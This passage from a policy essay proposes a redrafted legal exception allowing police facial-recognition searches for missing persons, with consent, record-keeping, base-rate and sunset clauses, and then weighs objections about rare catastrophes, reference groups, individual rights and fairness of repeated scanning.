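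5. If police find an adult, they may not tell anyone where the adult is without the adult's consent.
6. Police must record the reason for each search and its outcome. The data protection authority checks a sample and publishes yearly totals for each reason.
7. If fewer than 40% of the people police searched for over three years were in danger, police may not start a search without a judge's approval until parliament restores the emergency procedure.
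8. The exception ends after five years. Parliament may renew it only if it has received an independent evaluation of these records a year earlier.

The second sentence of paragraph 1 addresses the gap the Future of Privacy Forum points out in countries where missing-persons searches are an administrative task. Member states could adopt nearly all of this now as a stricter national rule.

Police could still look for the man with dementia on a freezing night, but they would need evidence of danger to look for the 17-year-old on his way to his uncle. The violent husband might persuade a court that his wife was suicidal, but police would not tell him where she was.

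The redraft would also stop some justified searches. A kidnapped 15-year-old who seems to have run away would not qualify until police found evidence of danger. Legislators could raise the age in paragraph 2 to 18, but in Germany that would increase the number of reports in the age group more than fivefold, and nearly all of them would be about children who had not been kidnapped. Legislators can use base rates to compare the two age limits, but base rates don't settle which one is right.

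### Threats with no history, and rights that don't depend on one

Some catastrophes have never happened, so they have no base rate. A break-even test can still show how likely one would have to be to justify an exception. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, a loss of €5 billion at the same value per life. A system that costs €11.5 million a year would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 435. People could then debate whether cameras could achieve that reduction, which is a better question than whether the attack would be terrible.

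This reply fails when the imagined harm is large enough. For an attack that would kill a million people, reducing the risk by 1 in 435,000 would be enough, and nobody can reliably tell such a number from one a hundred times smaller, so almost any power would pass the test. Requiring specific evidence of a plot is safer in these cases. Police would then miss an attacker they knew nothing about, but they would miss him with facial recognition too.

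Another objection is that politicians can choose whichever group suits their argument. A minister could cite every missing minor or only the few who are murdered. The choice matters less if the figures for frequency and danger cover the same group. AMBER Alert Europe instead paired the number of all missing children with how quickly murdered children are killed. Requiring ministers to cite figures for the category their clause covers would make such mismatches harder.

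The objection is stronger in an individual case. The girl police found in Frankfurt was both a missing teenager and a teenager in an acute psychological crisis, and these two groups probably face very different risks. The narrower group describes her better but may contain too few past cases to give a reliable rate, so a judge still has to use discretion.

The most fundamental objection is that rights shouldn't depend on frequencies. A kidnapped child has the same claim to be found whether five other children are missing or five thousand, and a woman crossing a square has the same claim to be left alone. The best reply is that legislators can accept this and still use frequency to estimate how often each version of a clause would override one person's rights to protect another's.

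This calculation won't persuade anyone who thinks that scanning every face in a public place is wrong whatever it achieves. It also leaves out fairness, because at 5 cents a scan, a million people scanned once count the same as a thousand people scanned a thousand times each. In Frankfurt, the people scanned most often would include those who live and work around the station, and perhaps the women who visit the advice centre that one of the cameras faces. A limit on how long police may watch any one place would protect them better than a more accurate count of missing children.
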